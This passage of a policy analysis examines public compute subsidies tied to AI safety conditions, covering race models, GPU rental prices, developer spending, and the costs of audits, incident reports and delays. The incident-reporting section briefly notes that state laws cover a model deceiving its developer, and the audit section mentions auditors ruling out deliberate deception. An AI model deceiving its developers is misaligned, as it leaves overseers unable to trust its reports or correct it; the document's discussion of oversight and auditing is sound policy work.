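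Certification could become expensive for the developer, though. Suppose α and β are again 0.5 and a developer spends $90 million on performance compute and $10 million on safety compute. To double its performance, it must spend four times as much on performance compute, or $360 million. To keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster, it must also raise its spending on safety compute to $40 million if θ is 1, or $160 million if θ is 2. Safety compute would remain a tenth of the total in the first case but rise to 31% in the second. Unlike paperwork, a fixed safety standard could therefore take a larger share of a large developer's budget than of a small one's, and the coverage share needed to make the standard acceptable would rise with the size of the model.

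An auditor must also be willing to fail a developer. *Both eyes open* (2023) models two ways of paying private regulators. A government could offer regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, but then they earn it only when companies behave badly. Or it could pay them in advance and take the money back if they miss an unsafe company. The second scheme suits a compute programme better, since the state hopes that most recipients will pass.

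Subsidies for safety work can also displace what companies would have spent anyway. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier and the firms can all pay for extra safety training, which reduces ordinary failures such as toxic replies or bad legal advice. If the firms are already doing their own safety training and the state subsidises the supplier's, the firms cut theirs by the same amount and the total doesn't change. To raise the total, the state has to subsidise the firms instead. If the firms do no safety training, it should subsidise the supplier.

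When a subsidy works in Tsoy's model, it raises both safety investment and profits, so companies would willingly accept it. Audits and fines also raise safety investment, but at the companies' expense. In one version of the model, where the cost of failures is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, a subsidy covering half the cost of that data leads firms to use about 41% more. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement, so the result applies better to a start-up's customer-service product than to the most powerful models.

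The compute subsidies in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* can likewise raise profits for the model supplier and the firms that adapt its model. The study measures consumers' gains, not safety, so its support for subsidies doesn't contradict Jensen and colleagues' warning.

### Rewards that make careful developers faster

Safety work often takes a developer time as well as money. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, build an evolutionary model around this, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

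The outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster a careless developer moves. Suppose it moves 1.5 times as fast. If the risk is above about 78%, developers do better by being careful, and they learn to be. If it is below about 33%, speed is worth the risk even for society as a whole, because in this model a disaster harms only the careless developer. Between those levels, everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues argue that only this middle range needs intervention.

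They then let a careful developer sanction a careless rival by slowing it, for instance by refusing to share knowledge, or reward another careful developer by helping it go faster. Either action also slowed the developer that took it. When sanctions were severe enough to stop a careless rival, careful developers won throughout the middle range. But sanctions could also suppress useful innovation in the range where speed was worth the risk. Rewards did not have this drawback, and in several scenarios they made development both safe and faster.

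The rewards came from rival developers, not from a state. A state that gave compute to careful developers would provide the same kind of help without slowing anyone down, but the amount needed could still be large. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a careful developer needs 2.25 times as much compute to match a rival that is 1.5 times as fast. If the state supplies all of the extra, its coverage share is 1.25/2.25, or 56% of the developer's total research compute. Against a rival that is only 1.2 times as fast, the share is 31%. Both shares would be higher if the careless developer could buy more compute in response.

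### What a delay costs when rivals keep going

A developer loses more from a safety test that delays a release if its competitors don't have to wait. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate how much more. In it, three frontier labs each choose what fraction of their compute to use to make their AI models more capable. Labs that finish sooner have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stake of all three.

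Before counting any benefit from lower risk, a month's delay reduces the value of a lab's stake by 0.25% because its profits come later. If neither rival waits, the lab also loses 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. If one rival also waits, the loss from worse odds halves, and if all three labs wait, nobody's odds change.

The illustrative frontier developer used earlier has a $10 billion compute bill and a 20% private discount. If its $500 million cost of delay is for one month in which no rival waits, Gan's formulas give the following.

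| Who accepts the delay | Cost to each, share of stake | Cost to each | Compute needed by each, at list price | Total for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 2.75% | $500m | $625m | $625m |
| Two labs | 1.5% | $273m | $341m | $682m |
| All three | 0.25% | $45m | $57m | $170m |

In this example, compensating all three labs for waiting would cost the state about a quarter of what it would have to pay one lab to wait alone. The offer would have to take effect only if every lab accepted, because a lab that signed first and found itself alone would lose far more than its grant was worth. The amounts grow with what is at stake. A lab with $100 billion at stake would lose $2.75 billion by waiting a month while the others went ahead, and its acceptance threshold would be 34% of its compute bill. If all three labs waited, the threshold would be about 3%.

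The size of this saving depends on how intense the race is, which Gan didn't measure. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The baseline also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, a much weaker contest is enough to produce the same behaviour. A lab that delays alone for a month then loses about 0.57% of the stake, only a little over twice what it loses in a shared delay. Compensating all three labs in the example would then take about $815 million of compute, more than the $625 million for one.

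Labs also benefit from lower risk. In the baseline, the first month of slower research by all three labs reduces the danger enough to be worth about 8% of each lab's stake, while the delay loses each lab 0.25%, so they would gain from it even without public compute. They don't slow down, for two reasons. A lab that slows alone gets only a third of the benefit, which its own losses cancel out, and once all had slowed, each would gain by speeding up again. A government that could assure each lab that the others would comply might therefore get more for its money than one that simply paid for delay.

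Jensen similarly argues that if each developer would take more care if it knew the others would, all of them may welcome penalties for cheating, and may even prefer harsher ones. UChicago Harris (2026), in its account of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, draws the same conclusion about AI companies that call for regulation, since common rules may let them keep up without sacrificing safety.

The models disagree about how much one developer's restraint slows its competitors. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's baseline the effect is modest. When one lab nearly stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three would bring. Smaller cuts by one lab have little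 effect on its rivals' pace. A state that pays one frontier developer to slow down should probably expect little additional restraint from the others.

Rivals that can watch each other may do better. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is slight, both firms race. If it is severe, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to the pace of safety research without government involvement. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. A modest compute offer that changed those expectations might have a large effect, though the paper does not model subsidies.

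In these models, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that abandons restraint gains a bigger lead if it can build up capabilities before its rival notices. A condition that makes developers disclose their internal capabilities could therefore be worth more to the state than the information itself. It could also reduce what the state must offer developers to delay, since each would have less reason to fear that the others were secretly racing ahead.

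Safety conditions that don't limit speed have a different weakness, because labs can still expand capability research. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety work rose from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs also raised capability research from 50% to 75% by taking compute from customer services. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% when the same amount of safety work was combined with a common speed limit. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no penalties or limits on speed. The companies accepted those terms together and without any compute in return, which fits the idea that shared conditions are easier to accept. But weak enforcement also makes conditions easier to accept, so the accord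 isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Grants that add a competitor

A state may want its grant to create a new frontier developer, as the EU does. In the race models, this causes harm that the grant's recipient doesn't bear. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. In its model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed and less to safety. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three.

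Giving existing firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, each can expect to gain from AGI, and more resources may let it do safety work without giving up speed. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk instead. The firms then expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they keep racing because staying out would not protect them from a disaster caused by a rival. UChicago Harris describes the resulting policy as limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It also reports an argument for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more cautious. A conditional grant to a new European developer might come close to such a project if its terms included safety work, but a promise to publish the model would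 not be enough.

### Why the models give no coverage share

Developers in these models do not choose between accepting compute with conditions attached and buying it elsewhere. Jensen and colleagues leave contracts that exchange a compute discount for a safety commitment to further research, and their developers cannot enter or leave the race. Their model therefore excludes the most common case in public programmes, a start-up that would not train a model at all without help. A month's delay costs such a company wages and rent, and it may lose a customer, but it often has no first place to lose. A race therefore makes little difference to its threshold for accepting the conditions unless it has a close rival.

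For frontier developers, θ is unknown. If it is below α/β, cheap compute makes an industry of similar developers safer even without conditions, and the case for paying extra to attach them is weaker. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which performance on some safety benchmarks improves with compute in the same regular way that general performance does, but they note that there is far less of this research. Benchmark scores also don't show how much more safety work a much more capable model would need. Even a good estimate of θ would describe only the public benefit of a condition. To find the coverage share, a state would also need to know the developer's compliance cost and private price for compute.

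## What the private alternative costs

The private price of compute is easier to observe than the unknowns in the race models. Cloud companies advertise rental rates, several firms compile them into indices, and Anthropic had to describe its computing costs when it prepared to sell shares in 2026. But a developer's outside option also depends on factors no price index covers, such as whether anyone will lend it money and what a supplier wants in return.

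### Rental prices in 2026

Suppliers rent out the same chip on different terms. A customer who pays the on-demand price can start and stop at will. A contract price is usually lower, but the customer commits to months or years and often pays part of the bill in advance. Spot prices apply to whatever capacity is free. Some suppliers can take spot chips back at short notice, which is a serious drawback for a training run that needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

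Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many companies still rent, has the best price records. The records up to April 2026 come from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that collects quotes from across the cloud market and surveys contract prices. Later readings come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*.

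| Date | Kind of price | H100, dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | On-demand | 2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | Contract | 1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | On-demand | Sold out |
| April 2026 | Contract | 2.10–2.70 |
| Mid-October 2026 | On-demand, advertised (median) | 3.53 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals | 2.74 |
| 28 November 2026 | "Implied" price | 2.95 |

The ranges exclude the cheapest and most expensive quarters of prices. On-demand H100s sold out in February and were still unavailable in April, and the middle of the contract range rose by about 35% between January and April. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite of spot and contract prices, which went only from $2.82 in January to $2.80 in March. The composite may not have reflected the rise because it gives more weight to the largest cloud companies. A state that used it to value its grants would not have accounted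 for the rise either.

By October suppliers were advertising on-demand chips again, but customers in completed rentals were paying about 22% less than the median advertised price. The index of completed rentals covers only neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and gives more weight to large deals. EconoTimes cautions against comparing advertised and completed-rental prices directly, so 22% is only a rough guide to the discount a large customer can get.

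Prices for newer chips are harder to establish. The November readings were $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300, but EconoTimes does not name the index or explain what an "implied" price is. The SemiAnalysis composite for the B200 was $3.68 in April. Either the price rose to about two and a half times its April level in seven months or the two indices measure different things.

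### How a price rise changes a public grant

A grant of a fixed number of GPU-hours gains value when rental prices rise. Britain's maximum grant of 1 million GPU-hours would have cost $1.7 million on H100s at the middle of the contract range in October 2025 and $2.4 million in April 2026. A start-up that would otherwise buy the same hours, and would have to spend $2 million on compliance, would have refused the grant in October and accepted it in April, although the state had not changed its offer.

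A grant of money loses value when compute prices rise. A $5 million voucher buys 2.9 million hours at the October price but only 2.1 million at the April price. A percentage subsidy, such as India's 40%, still covers the same share of the cost, so the state's bill rises with the developer's.

Higher prices also increase the amount of help that a developer short of cash needs. The start-up in the earlier example had $20 million, spent $2 million of it on compliance and faced a $30 million bill, so the state had to cover 40%. At the April price, $30 million buys 12.5 million GPU-hours. Six months earlier, in October, the same hours would have cost $21.25 million, and the state would have had to cover only $3.25 million, or 15%. The gap grew from 1.9 million to 5 million GPU-hours. A fixed grant of 2 million hours would have covered the gap in October but not in April, even though each hour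 was worth more by then.

### How large private discounts are

In the earlier bargaining examples, the start-up had a private discount of 10%. Real discounts seem to be larger, at 22% in the October readings, and in January the middle of the contract range was 32% below the middle of the on-demand range. If the start-up has to choose between public and private compute, a 22% discount raises its acceptance threshold from 15% to 27%, and a 32% discount raises it to 37%. Subsidies of 40%, like India's, exceed both thresholds. But on a $30 million bill, a 40% subsidy is worth accepting only if its conditions cost at most $5.4 million more than the private supplier's with a 22% private discount, or $2.4 million more with a 32% discount.

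This arithmetic uses the on-demand price as the list price, but a state may start from a lower one. Sarvam AI's bill before the subsidy, ₹246.71 crore for about 18 million GPU-hours, works out at roughly ₹138 an hour, or $1.60 at 2025 exchange rates. In the second quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis put contract prices at $1.80–2.10 and on-demand prices at $2.50–3.00. Sarvam's price was below the usual contract price even before India paid its 40%, and afterwards it was about $0.96, or half the contract price. If the Indian service was comparable, the official coverage share understates how good the offer was, because a state that negotiates a low price for its developers is already giving them a benefit.

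### What developers spend

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, based on press reports of documents the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Part of the total was a projection, because OpenAI prepared the documents before the end of the year.

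Epoch then estimated what it would have cost to rent the compute for the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Its estimate for all the models OpenAI released in the period was about $500 million, a tenth of the research bill.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. The last two columns below show how large a $10 million subsidy would be relative to each amount.

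| Developer | Research compute | Final runs | $10m as share of final runs | $10m as share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $480m (9.6%) | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141m | $32m (22.6%) | 31% | 7.1% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216m | $27m (12.3%) | 38% | 4.6% |

The same sum is about ten times larger as a share of OpenAI's spending on final training runs than as a share of its total research compute spending. The ratio is about eight for Z.ai and four for MiniMax. MiniMax's ratio depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs are about 12% of MiniMax's research compute spending. That is a low estimate, because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind those models from the total.

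A state that offers to pay half of a developer's training costs may therefore be offering 5% of the developer's research compute. A yearly budget like Shenzhen's, about $70 million, would have paid for every final training run of both MiniMax and Z.ai, but only a fifth of their research compute.

The final run is the better base for estimating the costs of a developer that can skip most of the experiments. A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments of its own, because ideas spread through publications and rumours and companies can train on the output of stronger models. MiniMax's high share fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

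Frontier spending has grown sharply since 2024. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, including staff (财联社, 2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute alone (Epoch AI, 2026).

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on all kinds of compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in that spending at fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. If Anthropic spent a tenth of its research compute on final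 training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs cost about $1 billion in the first half of 2026, though the proportion may have changed since 2024.

At October's rental prices, Britain's largest compute grant to a start-up is worth $2.7 million to $3.5 million. Anthropic spent that much on research compute in one to two hours. The illustrative frontier developer's $10 billion bill was also modest, since Anthropic now spends that much on research compute in about six months. The $625 million of compute needed to pay for a delayed release would be about 3% of a year's research compute at Anthropic's rate.

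### What private suppliers offer and demand

A frontier developer's private alternative is a set of long contracts, loans and investments. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its amended share prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 22 years of spending at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI told investors in February that its compute would cost around $600 billion and raised the figure to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

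Long contracts are cheaper per hour but inflexible. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending, and told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. Public compute available that quarter would have replaced Anthropic's most expensive hours, so it would have been worth well above the long-term contract price to the company.

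Anthropic could also end up with spare capacity if its customers cut back. At least $475 billion of its commitments are for cloud services, and Kahn notes that it owes much of this however little it uses. While it had spare capacity, free public hours would save it almost nothing, so an offer that was attractive one year could be worth little the next.

Suppliers also invest in their customers. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, while Amazon invested $5 billion with an option on up to $20 billion more (Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026)). Amazon had already invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025. It also provides a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute (capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Public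 programmes could also set conditions on the supplier's performance, since a start-up that bears audit costs and then waits months for its machine time gets a bad deal.

Loans backed by suppliers let a developer use chips that it could not buy outright. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose. That company buys Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit, because it benefits when more TPU systems go into use. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.

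A state could make a promise like Broadcom's by guaranteeing the unprotected debt, which would save at most about $124 million in interest in a full year. The saving would probably be smaller, because the protected lenders are also first in line for repayment. The state would pay out only if Anthropic defaulted, but it would carry that risk for years. For a frontier developer, the guarantee could easily outweigh the cost of paperwork conditions, but it would not cover a $500 million delay.

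Private support also has conditions. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity, shares of revenue and some rights to exclusivity, consultation or control. The developers got discounted compute but had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The report warned that such deals could make it costly to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

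The private alternative can be expensive. OpenAI used to receive only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, and it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. These costs are Kp in the threshold formula. They make a state's conditions seem less burdensome, but only if the developer can still avoid them. Once it has signed a ten-year private contract, it bears the same costs whether or not it accepts the state's offer.

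A developer that objects to a public compute offer's disclosure conditions may already be telling its cloud partner a good deal about its models. The risks differ, though. Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in developers that use their clouds and profit when those developers do well, while a government might publish what it learns or use it to regulate them.

### What each group can obtain

Frontier companies can get almost any amount of compute that suppliers can build. Investors had committed nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory don't depend on the rental market in the same way, because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind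 had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Measuring a subsidy against cloud prices would overstate the saving to such a developer.

Funded challengers such as MiniMax and Z.ai have alternatives, but fewer of them. MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud companies, and Z.ai appears to rent most of its compute. Contract prices in the SemiAnalysis survey assume the customer pays a quarter in advance on terms of three months or longer, which would be $35 million on a bill like MiniMax's. A company that has just sold shares can afford this. It is less likely to find a company like Broadcom to guarantee its debts, since the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

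Conditional compute could be worthwhile for these companies. Suppose a state's conditions cost a company $5 million a year and public compute replaced hours it would have bought anyway. MiniMax would break even if the offer covered 3.5% of its research compute, and Z.ai if it covered 2.3%. These thresholds equal about 16% and 19% of the compute for their final runs. A city government could afford either amount. A delayed release or an exposed trade secret could make the thresholds far higher.

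Start-ups and academics often have only the on-demand market. A start-up with no revenue can't safely promise to rent chips for three years, and university purchasing rules also make this harder for academics. Some cloud companies give young firms free credits in the hope of keeping them as customers. Google has advertised up to $350,000 for AI start-ups. At October's advertised price, that buys about 99,000 H100-hours, which is a tenth of Britain's maximum grant and not enough to train a large model. Start-ups and academics also suffer most in a shortage. From February to April 2026, on-demand H100s were sold out across the suppliers that SemiAnalysis tracked, so a team without a contract could have found none to rent even if it had the money.

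### Whether the fall in AI shares weakened the alternative

Shares linked to AI fell sharply in autumn 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. A fall like this can weaken a developer's outside option by making investors less willing to pay for compute. It can also strengthen that option by making compute cheaper if demand drops.

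The evidence on rents is mixed. H100 prices rose 2.1% in the week to 28 November, but at about the same time The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Both can be true if rents fell first for newer chips or in private deals.

Anthropic does not look much weaker. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), enough to pay for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate. On 17 November, in the middle of the slump, it was preparing to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. OpenAI is more exposed. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge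 to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026), and it needs investors to supply much of that. Even so, a government would have to offer OpenAI billions to make a difference.

A start-up without lenders could be hit harder. Suppose the cash-limited start-up can now raise only $15 million instead of $20 million. After compliance it has $13 million for its $30 million run, and the share the state must cover rises from 40% to 57%. If the slump also cuts rents by 20%, the run costs $24 million and the share is 46%, so cheaper chips offset less than two-thirds of the increase in the state's share. If a state fixed its coverage share before the slump, some of the companies it meant to help could no longer afford to accept.

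## What safety and disclosure conditions cost a developer

A developer's compliance cost is harder to observe than the price of a GPU-hour. It includes salaries and audit fees, but the largest items are lost sales and secrets that competitors learn. Costs that existing law already imposes don't count.

### What the law already requires

Three American states have passed laws regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, though the Illinois audit requirement starts a year later. According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), the California and New York laws both apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, and most duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

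Most recipients of public compute are far below that threshold. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format most common in training, so Britain's maximum grant of 1 million GPU-hours would provide at most about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on such chips, or 4% of the threshold. Almost any safety condition would be new to a start-up of that size, whereas a frontier developer must already do much of what a government might ask.

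| Condition | What the state laws ask of large developers | What a public offer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and review it every year | Minimum standards for its content |
| Incident reports | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Near misses and smaller harms |
| Pre-release testing | Publish summaries of risk assessments | Particular tests, chosen by the state |
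| Outside audit | One a year from 2028 (Illinois) | An earlier start, or an audit of the models themselves |
| Security | Describe how they protect unreleased weights | A fixed standard of protection |
| Delayed release | Publish a report by release day | A waiting period |
| Methods and data | Little, since they may redact trade secrets | Disclosure to the state or the public |
| Open weights | Nothing | Publication of the weights |

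The EU's rules overlap with these conditions. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

A compute contract that repeats these duties usually changes nothing, but it can make a difference if breaking the contract would cost the developer more than breaking the law. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $3 million for repeat violations. These sums are trivial for the largest developers, so the prospect of losing a large grant would deter them more.

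The legal baseline is also changing. The California Legislature considered a version of SB 53 that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them. Illinois is the only state that does so far, although DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that a federal discussion draft would make large developers hire government-licensed auditors and that Virginia is studying a similar scheme. A government that signs a three-year agreement with annual audits in January 2027 would get only one extra year of auditing from a developer covered by the Illinois law, so it should pay for one year of audits rather than three.

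### Frameworks and incident reports

Officials usually estimate the cost of this kind of compliance from the hours of work it takes. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how California estimated the cost of making businesses assess the risks of processing personal information. The state averaged the wages of office workers, compliance officers and lawyers to get $56.40 an hour, calculated a cost per business and multiplied it by the number of businesses it expected to be affected. The first-year total was between $89 million and $354 million. Officials expected the work to cost 15–30% as much in later years.

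The same method gives a rough cost for a safety framework. If ten people worked on one for a year, or 20,000 hours, it would cost $1.1 million at California's hourly rate, followed by $170,000 to $340,000 a year for updates. Safety specialists at a frontier developer earn far more, and at $250 an hour the first year would cost $5 million, the figure used for paperwork in the earlier illustrative case. A start-up could write a much shorter document, but if it still had to spend $1.1 million, that would be under 4% of a $30 million compute bill and 23% of a $5 million one.

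Estimates for the EU AI Act differ on whether compliance costs are fixed or rise with development spending. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the Act, cites two upper limits from other work, €400,000 for some systems and 17% of development costs. It treats these as equivalent, but they match only for a project costing about €2.4 million. For a start-up that spends $30 million on development, 17% would be $5.1 million, roughly ten times the fixed figure. The fixed figure is more plausible for a published framework, since a model that costs ten times as much to train does not need a document ten times as long. The percentage may suit conditions that make developers change the model itself.

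Incident reports cost even less. California asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Filling in the form takes hours, but the company has to notice the incident first. Keeping someone on watch around the clock for a year would cost about $494,000 at California's rate, though most start-ups would probably rotate the duty among their engineers.

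A wider definition of an incident would increase the burden on the developer. The state laws cover severe events, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases the risk. A government that also asked about near misses would get many more reports, and some would embarrass the company. It could reduce the embarrassment by publishing only anonymous summaries, as California does.

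### Testing and outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for private audits of AI companies, defines four levels of assurance. Auditors take more of the company's statements on trust at the lower levels and try to rule out deliberate deception at the highest. Higher levels tend to cost more and take longer. For illustration, suppose a light audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million, and the most thorough kind several million dollars a year.

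Recent assessments by outside groups suggest that the two lower figures are reasonable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a person-year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Six people from Apollo Research, another evaluation group, will work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If a specialist costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the two assessments cost about $265,000 and $1 million.

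The developer also has to provide compute and staff time for the tests. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, which took little of anyone's time. Running a long series of tests on a large model could cost much more, but a state that already provides compute can easily add some for testing.

These amounts are small for a frontier developer. A $5 million audit would equal a little over two hours of Anthropic's spending on research compute. Training is also getting more expensive, so a fixed audit fee is a shrinking share of its cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training programme in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A $3 million audit would fall from 1% of a $300 million programme to 0.1% of a $3 billion one.

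The same fee would be a much heavier burden for a start-up. At these assumed prices, a light audit would cost 9–22% of the value of Britain's largest grant ($2.7 million to $3.5 million) and a $1 million audit 29–37%, while the most thorough kind could cost more than the grant is worth. The British programme could therefore probably add a light audit without losing many applicants who need the full million hours. For applicants who want a tenth of that, the grant would be worth about $300,000, and most would turn it down if they had to pay for the audit. The government could avoid this by paying the auditor itself, which would also spare start-ups an early bill they may not have the cash to pay.

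The burden of an audit also depends on what auditors check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), written by a law firm for its clients, lists the audit and the safety framework among the most burdensome duties in the Illinois law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the same audit relatively modest, because it checks only whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. Both can be right, since an audit may be the heaviest duty in a fairly light law. But a developer could make this kind of audit easier by promising less, so a state that pays for one should also set minimum standards for the framework.

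### Costs that grow with the business

Delay can cost a developer far more than the test itself. The illustrative frontier developer lost $500 million by waiting a month while its rivals carried on. A six-week wait, the length of one of OpenAI's current outside assessments, would cost it nearly $700 million, compared with perhaps $1 million for the assessors. A start-up with twenty staff who cost $200,000 each a year would pay about $460,000 in wages over the same six weeks, on top of any lost sales.

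Assessors who start during training can avoid much of this delay, as Apollo's team intends to do at OpenAI. They would still not have tested the finished model, so a state might reasonably want a short final check. But a condition that gives assessors early access costs the developer far less than one that makes it wait for an assessment after training, and may reveal problems while they are easier to fix.

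Security costs money for equipment and guards, and also for wasted compute if tighter access rules slow down research. If new rules wasted 1% of research compute, Anthropic would lose about $190 million a year at its recent rate of spending, and a start-up with a $30 million compute bill would lose $300,000. A state that owns a supercomputer can supply much of the physical protection itself. Better security also benefits the developer by making its models harder to steal. A security condition makes little sense if the model's weights are about to be made public.

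Disclosing methods may harm a frontier developer more than any test. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, and refused to let the committee see it. White accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard for others to check.

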